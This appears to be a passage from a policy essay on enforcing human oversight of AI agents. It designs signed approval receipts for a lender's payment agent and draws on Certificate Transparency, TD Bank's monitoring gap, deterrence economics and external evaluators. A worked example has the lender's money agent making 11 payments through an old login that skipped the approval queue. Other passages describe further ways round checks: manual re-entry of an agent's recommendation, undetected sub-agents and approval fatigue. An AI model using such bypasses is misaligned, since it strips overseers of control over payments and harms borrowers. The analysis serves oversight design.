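Firefox began enforcing the requirement on desktop in February 2025 and later extended it to Android, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026).

For years this worked without a rule against unlogged certificates. An authority could issue one, but it would not work in Chrome. Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters* reports that a June 2026 update to Chrome's policy also requires authorities to log certificates.

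Refusal exposes mistakes quickly. In agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025), Andrew Ayer, whose company monitors the logs, named 16 authorities whose certificates some or all major browsers rejected. Most had used logs that at least one browser did not yet fully accept. People noticed these failures because they could not open the affected websites, whereas JPMorgan's missing data went unnoticed for years. Even so, only five of the 16 had fixed their systems when Ayer published the list, about a week after he first raised the problem.

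The requirement has exceptions. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* explains that it doesn't apply to private authorities that a company sets up for its own computers, and that companies can switch off enforcement for chosen domains. Chrome also stops enforcing it if a copy of the browser has gone 70 days without an updated list of logs. This keeps old browsers from rejecting good certificates, but it also removes the check when updates stop. The lender would likewise have to decide whether, if the approval system broke down, its bank should block large payments, including urgent ones, or let them all through.

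Google plans to make it harder to issue a certificate without logging it. Its *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a new type of certificate that consists largely of a proof that it belongs to a public tree of hashes. An authority could not issue one without adding it to the tree. Google and Cloudflare are testing the idea, and Google intends to begin the first public stage in early 2027.

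### An approval receipt for an AI agent

The lender could combine the broker's single route with the browser's receipts. Suppose the money agent wants to send a borrower a $24,000 refund:

1. The agent proposes the payment. It can't send the money because it has no login for the bank.
2. The checkpoint shows a loan officer the recipient, the amount and the reason, and the officer approves.
3. The checkpoint creates a receipt with those details, the officer's name, an expiry time and a number that it will never use again. It signs the receipt with a private key, a secret code that only the checkpoint holds.
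4. A gateway, the only program with a login for the lender's accounts, sends the payment and the receipt to the bank.
5. The bank checks the signature, compares the receipt with the payment, and confirms that nobody has used the number before. If anything is wrong, it refuses.

Each detail prevents a different failure. If faulty software changed the amount to $240,000, the payment would no longer match the receipt. If the gateway sent the same refund 5,000 times, as Knight's router did with its orders, the bank would pay the first and refuse the rest. The expiry time would stop somebody from saving an approval and using it after circumstances had changed.

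The gateway works only if no other login can move money. In the reconciliation example, the money agent made 11 payments with an old login that skipped the queue, and a new gateway would not have stopped them. The bank's check is a useful second defence because the bank would refuse those payments even if the lender had forgotten about the login. The bank would also have to add up payments to the same recipient, or three refunds of $8,000 would still go through.

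The private key matters as much as the bank login, because if the team that runs the agents can use it, that team can approve its own payments. The Market Access Rule requires exclusive control, which suggests giving the key to the lender's risk department, or to an outside firm if the bank doesn't trust the lender.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which would show a bank or other company whether it is dealing with an AI agent, and which one. An identifier would help the bank block a faulty agent without freezing the lender's other work, but it would not show that anyone had approved a particular payment. Agents can also start other agents to do part of a task, and Chan and colleagues warned that there were no good methods for detecting this. The bank might therefore see a familiar identifier on work done by an agent that the lender had never assessed.

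### What exists in 2026

Several of these parts are in common use, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. Many banks let a business require a second person's approval before a payment leaves its account. European payment rules generally require the code that confirms an online payment to be tied to the payment's amount and recipient, so the code stops working if either changes. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, a project's owner can block changes until other people approve them.

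Payment companies are also building systems for AI shopping agents. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a customer signs a digital "mandate" that sets out what an agent may buy. The customer can approve a particular basket of goods, or sign limits in advance and let the agent buy later. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced the following month, helps shops tell approved agents apart from other automated visitors. Mastercard's Agent Pay programme gives registered agents their own payment tokens in place of a card number.

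| System | Who runs it | What can fail | What a successful action doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access checks | Each broker, under SEC and FINRA supervision | An order that exceeds a limit | That the limit was sensible |
| Certificate Transparency | Browser companies and log operators | A connection to a site without enough receipts | That anybody examined the certificate |
| Second approval at a bank | The bank, with the customer's settings | A payment that only one person has approved | That the second person read it |
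| Protected code on GitHub | GitHub, with the project owner's settings | A change without the required approvals | That the reviewers understood it |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google and the payment companies that adopt it | A purchase outside the customer's mandate | That a person saw the final purchase |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa and participating shops | A request from an agent that the shop doesn't recognise | That the purchase was a good idea |

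The shopping systems help a shop or card company establish that a customer authorised an agent, which matters when somebody disputes a charge. That is a different question from the lender's, and the systems don't take a company's own oversight policy into account. There seems to be no public example of a bank that refuses a company's AI payments unless they come with a signed receipt from an independent checkpoint.

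The lender could still get much of the benefit now by asking its bank to require a second approval for every large payment. The agent could then prepare these payments but not release them.

Unreviewed default notices are harder to block, because a letter can be delivered without anyone's approval. The lender could have its printing company refuse unapproved letters, but an employee could still print one in the office. It may be better to check for review at the point where the notice has legal consequences. A court could refuse to hear a claim for the debt unless the lender attached proof that a person had reviewed the notice. An unreviewed letter could still frighten a borrower, but it would be much less useful to the lender. A credit agency could also refuse to record a default without that proof.

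### Passing on an AI's work by hand

A person can get around any check that applies only to AI agents. If the bank required receipts only for payments submitted by agents, a loan officer could read the agent's recommendation and enter the payment manually. An agent could also work inside the officer's browser, where the bank would see only the officer's login. Requiring agents to identify themselves would give companies a reason to present their agents as people.

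The SEC avoided this problem by applying its checks to every electronic order, whether a person or a program created it. If the lender's bank requires a second approval for every payment above $10,000, the rule applies whether the request comes from an agent, an officer, or an officer copying from an agent. The lender would have to review some payments that involve no AI, such as rent and tax, but it made only 90 of those in June.

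This doesn't help when an AI influences a decision without taking a separate action. If a loan officer refuses an application on a chatbot's advice, the refusal looks like any other human decision. Checking all refusals would at least ensure that a second person looked at the application, but it wouldn't show how much of the first officer's reasoning came from the chatbot.

### When approval becomes automatic

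A receipt proves that somebody approved an action, but if approval fatigue has set in, that person may not have read the request. A high approval rate, such as the 93% that Anthropic reported for its coding agent, can't show whether people are reading the requests. Suppose the lender's reviewers receive the 400 riskiest actions each day, and ten of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 97.5%. A careless reviewer who rejected 7% at random would have a lower approval rate, 93%, but would stop fewer than one of the ten harmful actions on average. To tell the two apart, the lender would have to include test cases with known errors, or compare the time a reviewer spent on a file with the time needed to read it.

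A better reason to worry is that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view, according to research cited by Mitchell and colleagues. Most approval screens work this way. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which careless approvals teach an agent that its mistakes were acceptable, because developers often train AI systems on people's reactions.

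People also look for ways past a refusal. Stark and colleagues found that Chrome users who met a Certificate Transparency error sometimes clicked through the warning or opened the site in another browser. The evidence came from users who had agreed to share error reports and from 75 help forum discussions, so it can't show how common this was among all users. It does suggest that a block is more like a warning if the same person can dismiss it, and that it works better if the alternatives are blocked too.

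The usual reply is that only consequential actions need approval. The numbers from the worked case support it:

| | Review everything | Review the 400 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 20,000 | 400 |
| Harmful actions among them | About 12 | About 10 |
| Time for each | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Actions per reviewer per day | 240 | 48 |
| How often a reviewer meets a harmful one | About every seven working days | About once a day |

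The narrower check misses about two harmful actions a day, but it gives each reviewer five times as long per file, and reviewers find real problems often enough to keep looking. This is probably worthwhile, since a reviewer who goes a week without finding a problem may well stop expecting one.

The reply depends on the lender knowing which 400 actions are riskiest. If default notices aren't on the list, even a more attentive reviewer won't see them. Narrowing the check therefore makes the definition of "consequential" more important, which is a good reason to take the job of writing it away from the team it would slow down.

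Mitchell and colleagues suggest further remedies, including rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important moments. They don't test how well these ideas work for AI agents. Asking the officer to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation would address the bias towards agreement more directly, but the officer and the agent would both do much of the same work.

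### Power and data at the gate

Whoever can refuse an action has power over everyone who needs it to succeed. Firefox takes its list of trusted logs from Google, so Google's decisions affect two competing browsers, and Google also runs logs itself. Browser makers partly caused the problems that Ayer investigated in 2025. Chrome had set a waiting period of 70 days instead of 30 for two of Google's new logs. Two logs run by DigiCert, a certificate authority, were missing from Apple's list, and Ayer could not find out why because Apple doesn't handle these applications in public.

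A bank or payment network that decided which AI agents to accept would have similar power, with more money at stake. It might reject a small developer's agent out of caution, or favour an agent from its own product line. A mistaken refusal could also delay refunds to the lender's customers.

Gatekeepers also collect information. Every domain name in a publicly trusted certificate becomes public, which can reveal a product that a company hasn't announced. Chromium's developers rejected proposals to hide the names because that would also have helped attackers and untrustworthy certificate authorities. Chan and colleagues raised the same concerns about privacy and concentrated power when they proposed ways to make AI agents more visible.

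Approval receipts can reveal less than certificates because they don't have to be public. The bank needs the recipient, the amount and a valid signature, but not the borrower's file or the officer's reasons, which an auditor could see at the lender when necessary. To limit banks' power as gatekeepers, a regulator could require them to accept receipts from any checkpoint that meets a published standard, give reasons for refusing one, and offer a quick appeal. Certificate Transparency's requirement for at least two log operators is also worth copying for the largest payments, since a second, independent signature would make it harder for a compromised checkpoint to approve improper payments.

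## Penalties, burdens of proof and the cost of compliance

A bank can refuse a payment without an approval receipt, but nobody is in a position to block a default notice that a loan officer prints in the office. For such actions, the lender will use the checkpoint only if bypassing it seems worse than using it. The law can influence that judgment by raising penalties, making bypasses easier to discover and prove, or making review cheaper.

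### When a bypass pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Applied here, a bypass pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose the lender would gain $200,000 by sending default notices unreviewed, mostly from saved reviewer wages and faster collections, and has a 2% chance of getting caught. A $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $20,000, so the lender still expects to gain $180,000. The penalty would have to exceed $10 million to make the bypass unprofitable.

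| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the gain is $200,000 | Penalty needed if the gain is $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $500,000 |
| 20% | $1 million | $250,000 |
| 50% | $400,000 | $100,000 |

The last column shows what happens if better software cuts the cost of review by three-quarters, so the lender gains less by skipping it.

Increasing the chance of detection tenfold is probably more useful than increasing the penalty tenfold, even though both raise the expected penalty by the same amount. A small lender with $3 million can't pay a $10 million fine, so at a 2% chance of detection, no expected fine could outweigh a gain above $60,000. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of deterrence research also found better evidence that the certainty of getting caught deters crime than that the severity of punishment does, although that research is mostly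 about crimes by individuals.

The maximum penalties in AI laws look small by this measure. New York City can fine an employer at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation of its hiring law, so the fine would offset a gain of $200,000 a year only if the chance of detection were about 37%. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which offsets a gain of only $20,000 if the chance of detection is 2%. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, still a bill when Kwon and Casper compared it with other laws, proposed at least $1 million a day. A 90-day breach would then cost at least $90 million, which would offset a gain of $1.8 million at the same 2% chance. Lawsuits and bad publicity make the real deterrent somewhat stronger.

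The formula also treats a company as one person. The manager who cuts the review budget may get a bonus this year, while shareholders pay the fine a decade later.

### TD Bank's unmonitored $18.3 trillion

US banks must watch for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the country, used software with about 40 rules to flag transactions for analysts to read. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), the bank accepted that little of its business reached that software.

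In 2008, TD began limiting what the software monitored. After about 2011, TD excluded all domestic automated clearing house (ACH) payments, which include wages and household bills, along with most cheques and all transfers between TD accounts. From January 2018 to April 2024, the software did not monitor 14.6 billion transactions, or 92% of the total. These were worth $18.3 trillion, 74% of the value of all transactions.

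TD monitored 8% of its transactions by count and 26% by value. These figures imply that a monitored transaction averaged about $5,000 and an unmonitored one about $1,250. TD would have trouble defending this as a focus on large transfers, because it never systematically reviewed its exclusions after 2008 and the unmonitored transactions were a mix of lower and higher risk. In 2012 TD raised its risk rating for domestic ACH payments to "medium", largely because it wasn't monitoring them. Staff proposed rules to cover them, and an executive refused. Another employee tried in 2019 and 2020, also without success.

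The main motive was cost. TD had a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not supposed to grow each year. It spent less on US anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose by about 26%. Two executives responsible for that work praised themselves in self-assessments for staying within budget. Between 2014 and late 2022, the bank added no new rules and removed at least nine. It made few other changes, and almost all of them were meant to reduce the number of alerts that analysts had to read.

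Even some transactions that reached the software had little chance of setting off an alert. TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017. In 2020 it added Zelle payments to two existing rules, which flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 over thirty days, so customers effectively couldn't trigger the rules through Zelle. The following year, executives told the bank's regulator that it had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

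Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, who sometimes deposited over $1 million in cash in a day and gave branch staff more than $57,000 in gift cards. Sze had tried many banks and said TD's procedures were by far the most permissive, so he probably took some of his business there because other banks had stricter checks. Branch employees reported him internally, but the understaffed team that received the reports told several branches to stop submitting them for certain customers, including his network.

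The alerts TD missed by switching off a rule on large cash deposits by businesses are a better measure of harm than the $18.3 trillion, most of which was presumably ordinary wages and bills. TD switched the rule off around 2011, planning to adjust it and turn it back on, but left it off until late 2022. According to the plea agreement, the rule would have produced about 161 alerts on the main account of a second network, which posed as a jewellery business, and another 271 on business accounts that Sze controlled.

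### What TD paid, and what has happened since

TD pleaded guilty in October 2024. The Justice Department's share of the penalties was $1.887 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network assessed a record $1.3 billion. The agencies counted some payments towards each other's totals, and Insurance Portal's *TD increases wealth management and insurance earnings by 43 per cent* reports a final total of $3.088 billion. Prosecutors gave TD a 20% discount for cooperating, but said its cooperation had been limited, partly because it had not told them about the monitoring gap.

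The other terms may matter more. The OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024) describes a cap on the total assets of TD's two US banks, and Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* puts that cap at $434 billion. If TD misses its deadlines, the OCC can order the banks to shrink by up to 7% a year. TD needs the OCC's consent to open a branch, and its board must justify its spending on remediation before it pays a dividend. TD must also accept outside monitoring, for three years under the plea agreement and four under FinCEN's settlement, and hire a consultant to look for old transactions it should have reported.

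Unlike a fine, which ends once the company pays it, a cap lasts until the work is done. TD's history supports using both. In 2013, FinCEN fined it $37.5 million for failing to report suspicious activity in a Florida Ponzi scheme, but the gap remained for another decade.

Two years later, TD has not finished the repairs. It spent $507 million on them in fiscal 2025, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reports another $561 million in 2026 and says TD expects to spend $350 million to $400 million next year, with work continuing into 2027. TD's *Disciplined execution* says the bank reduced its US assets by 10% while staying within the cap. The cap lasts until regulators are satisfied, according to Governance Intelligence's *TD Bank earnings reflect price governance and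 AML oversight failures*, and there seems to have been no announcement that they have lifted it. TD still plans to open 100 US branches by the end of 2028, if regulators agree.

Some employees have gone to prison. *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* (Ni, 2026) reports that two mid-level staff were sentenced in July. In October, a former branch employee admitted laundering about $4.8 million in exchange for small bribes, according to *Former Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals* (Appel, 2026). These cases concern people who helped move the money, not those who decided to leave transactions unmonitored.

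It is hard to say whether the gap in monitoring saved TD money. The $3.09 billion in fines comes to about $309 million a year over the roughly ten years in the plea agreement. If proper monitoring would have cost more than that, TD saved money, counting only the fines. Monitoring probably would have cost less, since today's repair bills include a decade of catching up. The cap has also reduced TD's growth. But in 2014 the bank's executives could not have known that they would get caught or that the penalty would be this large.

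### Liability for the gap itself

The plea agreement lists three elements for the charge of running an inadequate programme: TD was a financial institution, it failed to maintain an adequate programme, and it acted willfully. The government did not have to prove that TD's missing monitoring let any particular criminal through. By contrast, a borrower who sued the lender over an unreviewed default notice would usually have to prove that the notice was wrong and caused a loss.

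This kind of liability makes detection more likely, because a missing data feed can stay visible for years even if no victim comes forward. It also lets regulators punish a gap they have already pointed out. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, describes a $125 million FinCEN penalty against a broker that had failed to fix monitoring problems identified in a 2018 order. More than 50,000 foreign currency wires, worth over $10 billion, had gone unmonitored.

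The drawback is that a company may pay heavily for a gap that harmed nobody, as the brokers with missing text messages may have done. The word "willfully" also creates a bad incentive. Prosecutors used TD's internal warnings and chat messages to show what the bank knew, so another company's lawyers might prefer that employees not put warnings in writing. A duty to measure coverage every year would help, because a company that chose not to know would already be in breach.

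Courts can also shift the burden of proof. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers claimed unpaid wages from an employer that had not kept accurate records of their hours. The US Supreme Court ruled that the workers could rely on a reasonable estimate, and that the employer then had to disprove it. Under a similar rule for AI, courts could presume that nobody reviewed a default notice unless the lender produced a record of the review. Deleting logs would then hurt the lender's case. The lender should still be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, because records are sometimes lost by accident.

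### Rules that look at substance

Tax courts have long dealt with arrangements that obey the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a woman wanted shares that her company owned, but a dividend would have been taxed at a higher rate. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it six days after creating it, and called this a reorganisation. Each step followed the statute. The Supreme Court ruled that she still owed the tax because the second company had no business purpose.

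Congress wrote a version of this doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The penalty for failing is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts. The higher rate gives taxpayers a reason to disclose their more doubtful arrangements to the authorities.

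An AI regulator could ask whether a deployer would have arranged the work the same way without the oversight rule. A lender would struggle to explain why one program issues "recommendations" to refuse loans and another carries them out overnight. It could much more easily justify running a model on its own servers, because that protects borrowers' data whatever the oversight rules are.

The objection to a test based on purpose is that it creates uncertainty. Companies can plan for a clear rule, but they can only guess how an official will read their motives, and a cautious company may give up a useful arrangement that was legal. Purpose is also hard to prove, as US merger officials have found with deals like Nvidia's and Groq's. Advance rulings would reduce the uncertainty for honest companies but would take up some of the regulator's staff time.

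### Exemptions that expire

TD's exclusions lasted partly because keeping them required no decision. A law could instead let a category of actions stay exempt only while the deployer has a current justification on file, with the exemption expiring after two years unless someone renews it. For its reminder letters, the lender would record the reason for the exemption, the number of letters sent, the number of complaints and the name of the person responsible. If the letter agent began offering settlements, the lender would have to file a new justification.

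The EU already requires providers that exempt a system on the high-risk list to state in its database which condition they rely on, but it does not require counts or make the exemption expire. Treating an unregistered exemption as a bypass would also reduce the null compliance that outsiders face in New York. There is a precedent in US tax law, where the IRS has required large companies since 2010 to list the tax positions they consider uncertain.

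Paperwork alone would not have been enough at TD, because executives could truthfully say that rules covered Zelle. The filing should include evidence that the remaining checks work, such as how many alerts a rule has produced. A regulator would also have to read at least a sample of the filings, or companies would soon reuse the same paragraph at every renewal.

### Employees who know about the gap

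Employees often know about a bypass years before any regulator does. Suppose 20 people at the lender know that default notices skip review, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. This raises the total chance of detection from 2% to nearly 20%, and the penalty needed to deter the bypass falls from $10 million to about $1 million. But their decisions are not independent, because people who see colleagues stay silent tend to do the same.

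In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 17% of the large US corporate frauds they studied, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. But 82% of the employees whose names became public had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. The study covered only detected frauds, so it can't show what share of all fraud employees expose.

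California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and a Senate bill from May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed broader federal protection. For these protections to help expose gaps in oversight, they have to cover reports that a checkpoint is missing actions, even if no harm has been identified yet. The TD employee who warned about unmonitored cheques in 2019 knew they weren't being monitored but didn't know of anyone using them to launder money. Rewards would encourage more reports, including weak ones that someone has to investigate.

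### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions each year. The factories chose and paid the auditors, much as employers do under New York City's hiring law. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state's regulator.

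They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one, the old system continued. In the other, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

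Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come only from better auditors.

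Pollution also fell at factories under the new system, mostly at those that had been polluting the most, so the better audits did more than improve paperwork. The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, so it would be risky to copy only the random assignment of auditors and let factories keep paying them directly.

In a later experiment, the same researchers roughly doubled the number of official inspections at some factories, choosing the extra visits at random, and compliance barely improved. Each visit the regulator chose itself reduced pollution about three times as much as a random one, because officials had a good idea of who the worst polluters were. An AI regulator might therefore assign auditors at random but keep some freedom to choose which deployers to examine.

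### Evaluators inside AI laboratories

In 2026, proposals for frontier AI moved towards putting outsiders inside the companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He admitted that although Anthropic's own reports already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, read this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. Anthropic also promised outside evaluators permanent access, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

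In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. One is what *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls "Embedded Evaluators With Employee-Like Access". The others cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the overall pace of progress.

Access of that kind could fill a gap in release-based reviews. An evaluator with a laboratory's computing records could compare the number of agent runs with the number the company monitored. That comparison might well have exposed the evaluations Anthropic's monitoring missed. An evaluator who saw only documents the company selected would have little chance of finding them.

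The Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would have each developer "engage" an outside evaluator, who would publish an assessment of the company's risk reports. If the developer picks and pays that evaluator, the arrangement resembles the one that failed in Gujarat. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may also come to adopt its point of view. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant for a similar reason.

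The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal to require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release. The centre could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting. The rule's strength would therefore depend on the centre's staffing. The critique also suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

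### The "regulatory capture" objection

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). His charge, as in his objection to a lower computing threshold, was that the rules would favour leading companies over smaller rivals. He had made a similar argument in September, when he portrayed the alarm about AI as a political ploy (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he also thought developers should be responsible for the safety of their own products.

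Some supporters of regulation share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in which rules Congress chooses.

How far the objection applies to embedded evaluators depends on which companies must accept them. If the duty covers only the few largest laboratories, it mostly burdens the companies asking for it. If the threshold is low enough to include a 20-person start-up, that company may have to give evaluators scarce desks and staff time, a burden its larger rivals would barely notice. A government could reduce both the burden on small companies and the large ones' influence over the results by assigning the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on developers' revenue.

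### The case against heavy penalties

Heavy penalties can make reports less useful. The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that banks facing large fines for missing a launderer will report almost anything, leaving investigators with too many reports to tell which ones matter. US banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. TD had a similar problem even while it was monitoring too little. A consultant found in 2019 that outdated settings were producing large numbers of alerts and distracting staff from high-risk customers. If the penalty for one unreviewed letter could ruin the lender, it would probably send all 20,000 daily actions to its reviewers, who would soon stop reading them.

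Heavy penalties can also discourage a company from admitting a gap it has found. With a 2% chance of detection and a $10 million fine, staying silent has an expected cost of $200,000. Reporting the gap pays only if the authority cuts the fine by more than 98%, so a 20% discount would not persuade a company that considered only money. If whistleblowers raised the chance of detection to 20%, a discount of just over 80% would be enough. Leniency therefore works much better when violations are already fairly likely to be detected.

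Fines are hard to set for small firms. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the EU's AI Act sets maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, and small firms face whichever is lower. A company with €10 million in revenue would risk at most €300,000, which is less than the €400,000 that Yew and colleagues cite as the upper estimate for making some systems compliant. On these figures, the company might save money by ignoring the Act even if it were certain to be caught, unless the authorities also took its product off the market. Raising the fine could bankrupt it. Free test tools and standard logging software would reduce the cost of compliance without that risk.

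Strict rules can also push activity out of sight. After years of heavy money-laundering fines, some banks closed the accounts of money-transfer companies and charities instead of paying to monitor them. The US Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* (2023) warned that this can drive transactions out of the regulated financial system, although it also found that banks drop these customers because they bring in little profit. At the lender, a loan officer who fears punishment for a mistake made with the approved letter agent may go back to using a chatbot on a personal phone.
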